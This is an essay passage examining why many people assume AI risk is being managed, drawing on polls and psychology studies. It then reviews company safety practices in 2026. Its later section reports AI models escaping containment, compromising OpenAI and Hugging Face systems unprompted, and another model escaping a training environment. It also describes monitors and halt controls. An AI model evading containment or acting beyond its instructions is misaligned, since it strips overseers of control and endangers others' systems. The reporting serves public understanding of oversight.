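Of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll who were concerned about human survival, just over half were very concerned and the rest only somewhat. A person can tell a pollster that AI might threaten humanity and then not think about it again for months.

*Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, compares such worries with more immediate ones. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people worried much more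 about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses, than about a future catastrophe. Reading about existential threats made people more afraid of them, but present problems still worried them more.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found that it does not. Their participants' ranking of risks is harder to interpret as evidence about confidence in authorities, because people may have ranked catastrophe lower if they thought it unlikely or distant, or if they expected someone to prevent it.

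Feinberg and Willer argued that dire warnings about the climate could make people doubt the danger, especially people who believe strongly in a just world. In the experiments, dire headlines about AI made people more worried on average. Some strong believers in a just world may have become less worried without changing the average much, but there is no sign of widespread denial.

Some evidence suggests that worry about AI has some depth. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. These respondents may have been thinking of jobs rather than AI risk.

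Campaigners still find it hard to turn this concern into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk has not produced lasting public engagement. The obstacles they name include that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and don't connect extinction with their own lives, none of which requires trust in authorities.

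Resignation could produce the same inaction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". According to compensatory control theory, someone who feels this way should be drawn to a strong authority. The AP-NORC results offer little support for that, since a large share of Americans trusted neither of the parties that might provide such authority.

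### Are people who know less about AI more trusting?

If Shepherd and Kay are right that confusion increases trust, the people who understand AI least should trust the authorities most. The international figures only partly fit this prediction. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, according to Futurism, and India was the most trusting country. But Germany was also among the more trusting countries, and about half of Germans had heard a lot. Countries also differ in so many other ways that such comparisons are weak evidence about individuals.

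In the United States, Gallup found that 70% of people considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose and then fell over that period, ending slightly higher than it began. Among adults under 30, the share who trusted businesses fell from 30% to 20% in one year, while familiarity with AI grew. This is consistent with the idea that understanding reduces trust, but young adults also became more worried about their jobs that year.

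Using AI does not seem to make people less worried about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of people who used AI daily were worried about it in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans.

Studies disagree on whether people who know more about AI are more wary of it. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI and another in which people with more technical skill trusted AI more. In the paper's own surveys, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated possible developments from a list of 71, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. Their knowledge may justify this, or they may think too highly of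 their own field, but confusion about AI can't be the reason they see less risk.

Feelings about AI predict trust more clearly than knowledge does. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. Trust may make people less worried, or people who see little danger may think regulating AI is easy. As with COVID-19, people may also have taken into account what they expected the authorities to do when they said how concerned they were.

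### What do officials assume?

Hardly anyone has surveyed officials about AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from people who lobby them. The head of a think tank that urges governments to take catastrophic AI risk seriously wrote in 2026 that policymakers tacitly assume the people building AI must know how to make it safe. The companies do not say this, and Hubinger at Anthropic has said the opposite about superintelligence. If this account is right, officials are leaving the problem to companies that most Americans distrust.

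The writer admits to having a stake in this. The writer runs an organisation that informs officials, and so has a reason to find them badly informed, and the account is part of an argument for funding more such work. The writer also infers the assumption from meetings and quotes no official who stated it. But officials who agree to meet a think tank about AI risk are probably better informed than most, so the meetings may make officials in general look more knowledgeable than they are.

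The same account describes other reactions that would need different explanations. The writer says many officials have never discussed catastrophic risk, so they may have no assumptions about it. Some wonder whether the latest advances are just hype, a form of minimising that Brookings has also described. By the writer's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence. The low number is consistent with any of these reactions.

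If officials do rely on AI companies' expertise, each group may be expecting the other to act. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. A citizen who trusted either group would then be trusting people who were waiting for the other. Researchers could test whether officials rely on the companies by asking officials, anonymously, whether they think AI companies know how to control a system more capable than its makers.

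### Has anyone tested the theories on AI?

No one seems to have published a study that measures system justification, just-world belief or compensatory control together with attitudes to AI. Psychologists have applied these ideas to many other subjects. *Just-World Beliefs, System Justification, and Their Relationship with People’s Health-Related Well-Being*, for example, reviews the research on health.

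*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on governments' own use of AI. Some people read about the benefits of using AI for routine government tasks, while others read about the problems of handing decisions to it. Both groups felt less in control, but trust in the government rose among those who read about the benefits and fell among those who read about the problems. If a loss of control always increased trust in the government, trust should have risen in both groups. But the government was introducing the AI, so people were unlikely to look to it for protection. The result doesn't show how they would react if the threat came from a private company's AI and the government could protect them from it.

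The missing study would ask the same people about four things:

- how likely a catastrophe from AI would be if no authority did anything;
- how much of that danger they expect the government, the companies, experts or anyone else to remove;
- how strongly they justify the system, and how dependent they feel on each of these authorities;
- their party, national pride, knowledge of AI and beliefs about which safety rules already exist.

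If system justification leads people to delegate, those who score high on it should expect the authorities to remove more of the danger, even among people of the same party with similar knowledge. A simple correlation of 0.1 would be large enough to interest researchers, and a survey of about 780 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AP-NORC poll was nearly three times that size, so adding the questions to an existing national poll would be enough for a first test.

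A correlation would still leave the motive in doubt. An experiment could address this by giving all participants the same description of an invented agency's staff, powers and record. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read a reminder of how much they depend on the government. If this group rated the agency as more competent, something other than the evidence must have raised their opinion of it.

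## Is confidence in authorities a comfort or a fair inference?

People who assume that someone is handling AI risk may do so because the thought is comforting, but there are at least three other explanations. They may be relying on experts, as everyone has to on most subjects. They may expect one of the many other people who have heard the warnings to act. Or they may never have thought about it until a pollster asked. Calm about AI is consistent with all four explanations, so it is not evidence for system justification in particular.

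The best argument that this confidence is a comfort is that, unlike a driver's belief that their brakes work, an individual's belief about AI has little effect on what happens to them. A citizen who wrongly believes that regulators have AI under control will probably live through the same events as one who knows better, because a single opinion hardly affects policy. Checking the belief is hard work, and giving it up is unpleasant. The public evidence is also mixed enough to allow a reassuring interpretation, since companies have safety teams and governments hold summits. Even a mild wish for comfort could then be enough to shape what someone believes, whether it comes from dependence on the authorities or, as the social identity critics would say, from pride in one's country.

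However, distrusting the government has as few consequences for an individual as trusting it, and most Americans distrust it on AI. When being wrong has few consequences, any motive can influence what people believe, including motives to be alarmed.

### Relying on experts

Nobody can check everything they believe. Most airline passengers can't inspect an engine, and engineers who can must still rely on doctors for medical advice. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that people can have good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to think that *others* have good reasons to believe it. Because experts know more than laypeople about their subject, he concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A person who defers to experts for this reason may be calm about AI without being motivated by a wish for comfort.

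Hardwig's argument requires the layperson to have good reasons to think the experts have good reasons for the particular belief in question. Airline passengers can point to decades of safe flights and to broad agreement among engineers. AI experts disagree about the size of the danger, and Hubinger of Anthropic admits that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Deferring to experts means believing what they say, and the people closest to the work do not agree that the risk is under control.

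Deference can also harm other people. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén suggests that thinking for oneself sometimes benefits the group, and rejects the idea that people should do it for their own benefit. This could apply to AI. If a thousand people are calm because they all read the same reassuring expert, their calm adds nothing to that expert's opinion, but a newcomer could easily mistake it for a thousand separate judgements.

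There is some evidence that people substitute trust for knowledge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. For hazards people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw much less risk and more benefit. For familiar hazards, trust was not significantly linked to either.

A much larger study contradicted this finding. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered replication in which 1,070 people rated 33 hazards. In analyses they had not preregistered, a lack of personal control seemed to matter more than a lack of knowledge. Some of the same researchers had already found this pattern in three studies of COVID-19, meat eating and climate change. Trust in the authorities predicted people's judgements of risk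 only when they felt they lacked control.

Pauer and colleagues connect the result with compensatory control theory, which would make it evidence that confidence in authorities is a comfort. But a fair inference could produce the same pattern. The safety of a nuclear power station depends on its operators and regulators, while the safety of a bicycle ride depends largely on the cyclist, so a sensible person would consider the quality of the regulator when judging the power station but hardly at all when judging the bicycle ride. AI is more like the power station. The survey asked whether people had less control than they would like, which combines having little control with being unhappy about it, so the answers do not separate the two explanations.

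Siegrist (2021) noted in an earlier review of this field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked. The meaning of trust is another difficulty. In *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) define social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for managing things like technology and public health. Someone may be willing to rely on a regulator only because there is nobody else, without thinking it competent.

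### When nobody else looks worried

People also judge danger by watching each other. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Falkovich's essay on COVID-19 takes its title from this experiment, and Yudkowsky (2017) describes the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

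If three students together had each been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one of them would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone did so in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a very small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own worry, see everyone else looking calm, and conclude that nobody else is worried. He uses this to explain why people leave a building when a fire alarm rings, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He concludes that people who hesitate when they see smoke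 do so more from fear of embarrassment than from doubt that there is a fire.

Yudkowsky applied this to people who said it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). They were implicitly waiting for some future event before they started. As Grace (2021) summarises the argument, no development will ever make the danger so clear that everyone knows it is acceptable to be alarmed. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

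One reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If so, institutions could also train people to respond to an agreed warning sign for AI. Grace's own reply, according to a summary of *Beyond fire alarms*, was that there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons, yet people have been very cautious about some of these risks, so social permission to worry can build up gradually.

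The polls on AI do not show whether pluralistic ignorance persists. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But people answer pollsters in private, so they would give the same answers even if each worried person thought the others were calm. Pollsters could test for this by asking people to guess how many others are worried.

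### Leaving it to the other bystanders

People who wait for others to act may also feel less responsible. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The smoke experiment could not isolate it because the students could see one another's faces. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested it by keeping people apart.

Students sat in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some students believed that they alone could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it.

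| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's own formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that each bystander reports the seizure and *n* is the number of bystanders. The formula assumes that bystanders decide independently. Although each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure would have been about the same, but the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, a single bystander would have acted about half the time, and a group of five would not have acted at all.

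Diffusion of responsibility therefore delayed help without making it less likely in the end, whereas groups in the smoke room were far less likely to report the smoke than people on their own. This may be because the students in the smoke room could see one another looking calm. If this applies to AI, how many people hear a warning should matter less than how unconcerned they look.

The seizure experiment also shows why inaction is poor evidence of confidence. Darley and Latané found that students who had not reported the seizure often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was being taken care of. They seemed more upset than those who had reported it. Students who reported the seizure were visibly relieved to hear that "everything is under control". Their relief need not have been wishful thinking, since the experimenter had apparently just gone to check.

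In one version, each student believed that the other bystander was a pre-med student who occasionally worked in emergency wards. If people tend to leave action to someone competent, these students should have held back, but all five reported the seizure. Five students are too few to establish much, and reporting an emergency takes no medical skill. Still, the result suggests that diffusion of responsibility depends on how many others are present, whereas institutional confidence depends on believing that someone competent is in charge.

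Outside the laboratory, bystanders usually step in. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which one or more bystanders intervened about 90% of the time, most often when the most people were around. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a psychology text, calls what appears to be the same study the first large-scale test of the bystander effect in real life. The finding is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because a crowd can be more likely to produce one helper even if each person in it is less likely to help. A street fight is also easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model, so bystanders have less room to mislead one another.

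### People who have not thought about it

Inattention may account for more people's confidence than the other explanations do. Public problems compete for attention, and most people also have jobs and families to think about. Many who seem calm about AI may not have reached any conclusion about who is managing it. When a pollster asks, they have to answer on the spot, and their general opinion of the government is the obvious basis for an answer. This would also help explain why answers depend so much on which party is in power.

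If people have no settled belief, their answers should change from month to month and with small changes of wording. Pew's polls suggest that wording matters, since Americans expressed more trust in their country to regulate AI than in its government.

Inattention is easy to mistake for avoidance, because both inattentive and avoidant people read little about AI. But people who avoid a subject to protect a comforting belief should skip bad news and still read good news, as the people most affected by the recession did in Shepherd and Kay's study. Inattentive people should skip both, and should be fairly easy to inform because they have no comforting belief to protect.

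### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations lead to different predictions about what makes people more confident and how they respond to bad news about the authorities.

| Explanation | What should increase confidence | Likely response to news that the authorities are failing |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to defend the system | Feeling dependent or threatened, with no new evidence | Avoid the news or find fault with it |
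| Reliance on experts | Evidence that the authorities are competent | Lose confidence |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Knowing that many others have heard the warning | Keep waiting for someone else to act |
| Inattention | Very little, as there is no settled belief | Form an opinion for the first time |

An experiment could test the first two explanations together by reminding some participants how much they depend on the government before everyone rates an invented AI agency. Half the participants would read that the agency had caught several dangerous models before release, and half that it had missed them. If people are making a fair inference, the agency's record should strongly affect their ratings and the reminder should have almost no effect. If they want comfort, the reminder should raise the agency's rating, especially when its record is bad.

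On this test, the pandemic evidence suggests inference more than comfort, since trust in the government in England was lowest when cases were highest and the public was in most danger.

Testing for diffusion of responsibility requires a different experiment, in which some people learn that millions have read the same warning and others learn that they are among the first. If the first group becomes less willing to write to a politician but no more confident in any authority, they are waiting for other citizens to act, and system justification does not explain their reluctance. Two explanations may also apply to the same person. Someone might be inattentive at first, hear an official say that all is well, and then defend that belief because it is pleasant.

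### How much is a reassurance worth?

A fair inference from an official's reassurance depends on how likely the official would be to give it if things were going badly. An invented example makes this clear. Suppose that someone starts at even odds that AI risk is being managed. If it is, officials will reassure the public 95% of the time. If it is not, they will still do so 80% of the time, perhaps because they want to prevent panic or have misjudged the situation. After hearing a reassurance, the person should put the probability that the risk is managed at

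(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The reassurance is almost no evidence that the risk is managed, because officials would probably have given it either way. If they were more candid, and reassured the public only 20% of the time when the risk was not managed, the same reassurance would raise the probability that it was managed to about 83%.

In the first case, silence is more informative than reassurance. If officials who nearly always reassure people don't do so, the probability falls from 50% to 20% (0.05 / 0.25). A fair-minded person should therefore raise their estimate by 4 percentage points after a reassurance and lower it by 30 after silence. A fair inference should be able to move in both directions, but not necessarily by the same amount. Researchers who expected equal changes would wrongly conclude that this person was biased towards alarm.

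Repeated reassurances add evidence only when the sources are independent. If ten officials examined the problem separately and all reassured the public, the probability would rise to about 85%, even with the less candid officials. If all ten were repeating the same briefing, it would stay at 54%. People who hear many reassurances about AI seldom know how many separate investigations produced them.

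The example suggests another way to detect a wish for comfort. Researchers could ask people how likely officials would be to reassure the public if AI risk were *not* under control, then show them a reassurance and measure how much their confidence rises. Anyone who answers 80% and still becomes much more confident is not reasoning from their own estimate. The wish for comfort could also bias the estimate itself, so researchers could check whether reminding people of their dependence makes them think officials are more candid.

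### Can distrust be comforting too?

People who think that nobody competent is in charge may have motives of their own, such as wanting to seem clever. Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht, in *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019), found that laypeople tend to think cynical people are more intelligent than others. But in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynical people generally did worse on tests of ability. More able people tended to be cynical only where their society gave them good reason to be, while less able people were cynical everywhere. The more able group's attitude resembles a fair inference because it follows the evidence. Stavrova and Ehlebracht studied cynicism about human nature, though, and a person can think well of human nature and still doubt that any regulator understands AI.

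Distrust can also be an excuse for doing nothing. In *The social consequences of conspiracism*, Jolley and Douglas (2014) found that people who read material supporting conspiracy theories about governments were less inclined to take part in politics than people who read material refuting them. The difference was linked to feeling politically powerless. In a second experiment, reading conspiracy theories about climate change made people less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Believing that nobody can control AI may similarly excuse someone from writing to a politician, as much as believing that experts have it under control.

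Suspicion of people in power may protect the system itself. Jolley, Douglas and Sutton (2018), in *Blaming a few bad apples to save a threatened barrel*, proposed that conspiracy theories do this by blaming society's troubles on a few wicked people. In a pilot study of 98 British students, those who believed more conspiracy theories scored somewhat higher on the general system justification scale (correlations of 0.23 and 0.32 for two measures of conspiracy belief).

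In the first of three experiments that followed, 120 British residents read either that many people thought the country had reached a low point or that it was doing fairly well. The gloomy text raised belief in well-known conspiracy theories from 3.31 to 3.79 on a 7-point scale. In the second, 159 students read one of the two texts, and some then read arguments that the death of Princess Diana was no accident. These arguments raised satisfaction with British society from 4.48 to 4.95 on a 9-point scale among students who had read the gloomy text, but made no reliable difference among those who had read the cheerful one.

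In the third experiment, which tested the explanation, everyone read the gloomy text. The 51 people who also read about Diana were more satisfied with society than the 58 who did not (4.87 against 4.01). They also put slightly more of the blame for problems such as crime and pollution on individuals and small groups, although on average they still blamed society more.

These results are fragile. The Diana text took the students about three minutes to read, and the comparison groups read nothing in its place, so its readers may simply have had time to get over the gloomy news. In the last experiment, Jolley and colleagues excluded a third of the participants for reading too fast. Only one group had the long text to read, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in the groups being compared. Jolley and colleagues add that few participants were committed believers in conspiracy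 theories, and that such believers may well want to overturn the system.

Whether a conspiracy theory supports or undermines the system may also depend on whom it accuses. Mao, Zeng and colleagues distinguish theories about people's own group from theories about outsiders in *Explaining the paradox of conspiracy theories and system-justifying beliefs*. For AI, people who are proud of their own institutions would find it easier to suspect a foreign laboratory than their own government.

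If Jolley and colleagues are right, distrust of AI companies does not rule out system justification. Someone might blame the danger on a few reckless executives and still believe that the country's institutions are basically sound and would cope under better leaders. Pollsters would count this person as lacking confidence. But a theory that can explain both trust and distrust in leaders is hard to test unless researchers predict in advance which one they will find. Even the effect of threat is uncertain. In the second experiment, students who read only the gloomy text were, if anything, less satisfied with society than those who read only the cheerful one (4.48 against 4.81, *p* = .052).

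### Do people see plots because they lack control?

Compensatory control theory suggests that people who feel helpless might prefer conspiracy theories to the thought that nobody is in charge, because a secret plot at least means that somebody is in control. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, tested this in six online studies that recruited about 1,900 people. Participants typically recalled either an event they could not control or something neutral, such as last night's dinner, and then rated how much they believed conspiracy theories.

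Recalling a lack of control did not increase conspiracy beliefs in any of the six studies. Across the five with a suitable comparison, the combined effect was *d* = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.13), so any real increase is probably small. The task did reduce people's sense of control in the first study, unlike in the large replication of the experiment on God, so the lack of an effect in the first study is more informative.

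The last study also varied how competent the government seemed. Some people read about its well-organised response to Hurricane Irma in 2017 and others about its disastrous response to Hurricane Katrina. Reading about one official failure apparently did not make people more likely to suspect a plot, since conspiracy beliefs were almost the same in both groups (4.06 and 4.11 on a 7-point scale). Lowering people's sense of control made no difference in either group.

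People who generally felt less in control did believe more in conspiracies. The correlations between sense of control and conspiracy belief were about −0.24 and −0.22 in the two studies that measured this. Stojanov and colleagues point out that long-lasting helplessness may have effects that a short writing task does not. Conspiracy theories may also make people feel helpless, as Jolley and Douglas found, or something else, such as anxiety, may cause both the helplessness and the belief.

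Suspicion of AI seems to depend more on what people think AI is like. *Suspicious of AI* (2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people. In the experiments, describing AI as more autonomous and less interdependent increased belief in AI-related conspiracies, mostly because people then saw it as a greater threat to society. This fits poorly with the idea that people under threat turn to the authorities for comfort, since some of these theories involve authorities planning to use AI to oppress humanity. In other theories in the study, AI itself will oppress humanity, and a measure that includes these could easily count an ordinary worry about losing control of AI as a conspiracy belief.

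### Forecasting disaster as if nobody will react

Pessimism about the authorities can come from a mistake as well as from a motive. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, proposed that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, as if everyone will sleepwalk into the danger. His examples include Marx's prediction that ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, which didn't come true because programmers fixed them. In the formula *R* = *p* × (1 − *m*), *m* is the share of the danger that people expect authorities to remove, and this bias makes it too low.

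Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" can turn into "there will be a disaster", and the unconditional version may be more effective at getting people to act. If they do act and prevent the disaster, the forecaster looks foolish. An optimistic forecast could also undermine itself, because if enough people trust others to react, too few may do so.

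Schubert presents the bias as one reason to worry somewhat less about human extinction, but warns against relaxing efforts to prevent it. Readers of his essay offered counterexamples, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, which happened even though people saw them coming. One reader pointed out that examples on either side prove little without a representative sample of past warnings. Nobody in the discussion had such a sample, so the bias remains plausible but unmeasured.

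Schubert also thinks that sleepwalking is more likely when people cannot see a disaster coming in time or cannot do much once they do. Programmers in the 1990s knew when the Y2K bug would strike and how to fix it. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive and, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody knows how to prevent the disaster it would cause. A forecaster may therefore reasonably doubt that the authorities will cope with it, even if people have usually coped with other dangers.

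## How far is AI risk being managed?

By December 2026, the leading AI companies and several governments employed people to work on AI risk. It is much less certain that these organizations understand the risk, or that any of them has both the power and the incentive to control it. The companies know most about their own models but compete with one another, and most of the public bodies that study the models cannot give a company orders.

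### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

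A few weeks later, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules.

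OpenAI later decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. By 8 September, it had begun releasing Astra, according to Fortune (2026).

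On 20 September, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused again, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new controls for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A fast halt helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and in August OpenAI's target for raising an alert about suspicious activity was 30 minutes.

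The pauses are the best evidence that an AI company will act on a danger even when doing so hurts the company. But both pauses followed an escape, and the second escape happened about a month after OpenAI had announced stronger controls. OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop and resume. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that some readers asked what evidence outsiders would see that the safety work was finished. Others wondered whether companies might use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing in the article supports that suspicion, but outsiders could not rule it out.

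Financial pressure made the August pause more convincing but also harder to prolong. Liu notes that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The new monitoring was also expensive, using about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

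OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the thorough, evidence-based arguments that engineers make for the safety of aircraft and nuclear power stations. In September OpenAI called that rigour an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, but by November it had introduced safety cases of its own.

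### Anthropic withdraws a promise

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models became dangerous faster than it could introduce adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one company may achieve little if the others carry on. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

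This reasoning is coherent, but every company could use it, and if they all did, none would ever stop. OpenAI's pauses later that year suggest that a company can stop alone for a couple of weeks, though they don't show that it could stop for a year.

Anthropic (2026) replaced the promise with safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that nobody can yet secure a model against the world's most capable hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

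Anthropic also acknowledged that its tests could not settle whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon, even though it had the best access to them. The models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

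The policy changes often. Anthropic lists four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and another took effect in July. Revising it is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a citizen reassured by a company's policy would have to keep checking that it hasn't changed.

### What could outsiders check?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's reassurances more closely than anyone else outside the company. It accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, but they give it free access to their models. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

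In the autumn, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. A company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI was probably the main reason.

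The estimate is rough. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many tests, the main analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messy, open-ended work may also have been slower.

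Readers cannot examine much of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing them might even have increased the danger. But the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

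METR could also compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, but it considered a figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty around it.

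A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had crossed the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

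In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This gave independent support to the belief that Anthropic's models at the time were fairly safe, but less support to the belief that the company would announce promptly when things changed.

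Some insiders had lost confidence altogether. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Resignations deserve some weight, since these people gave up good jobs and knew things that outsiders did not. But staff who disagree with them mostly stay and make no announcement, so departures are a one-sided sample of staff opinion.

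### What can governments compel?

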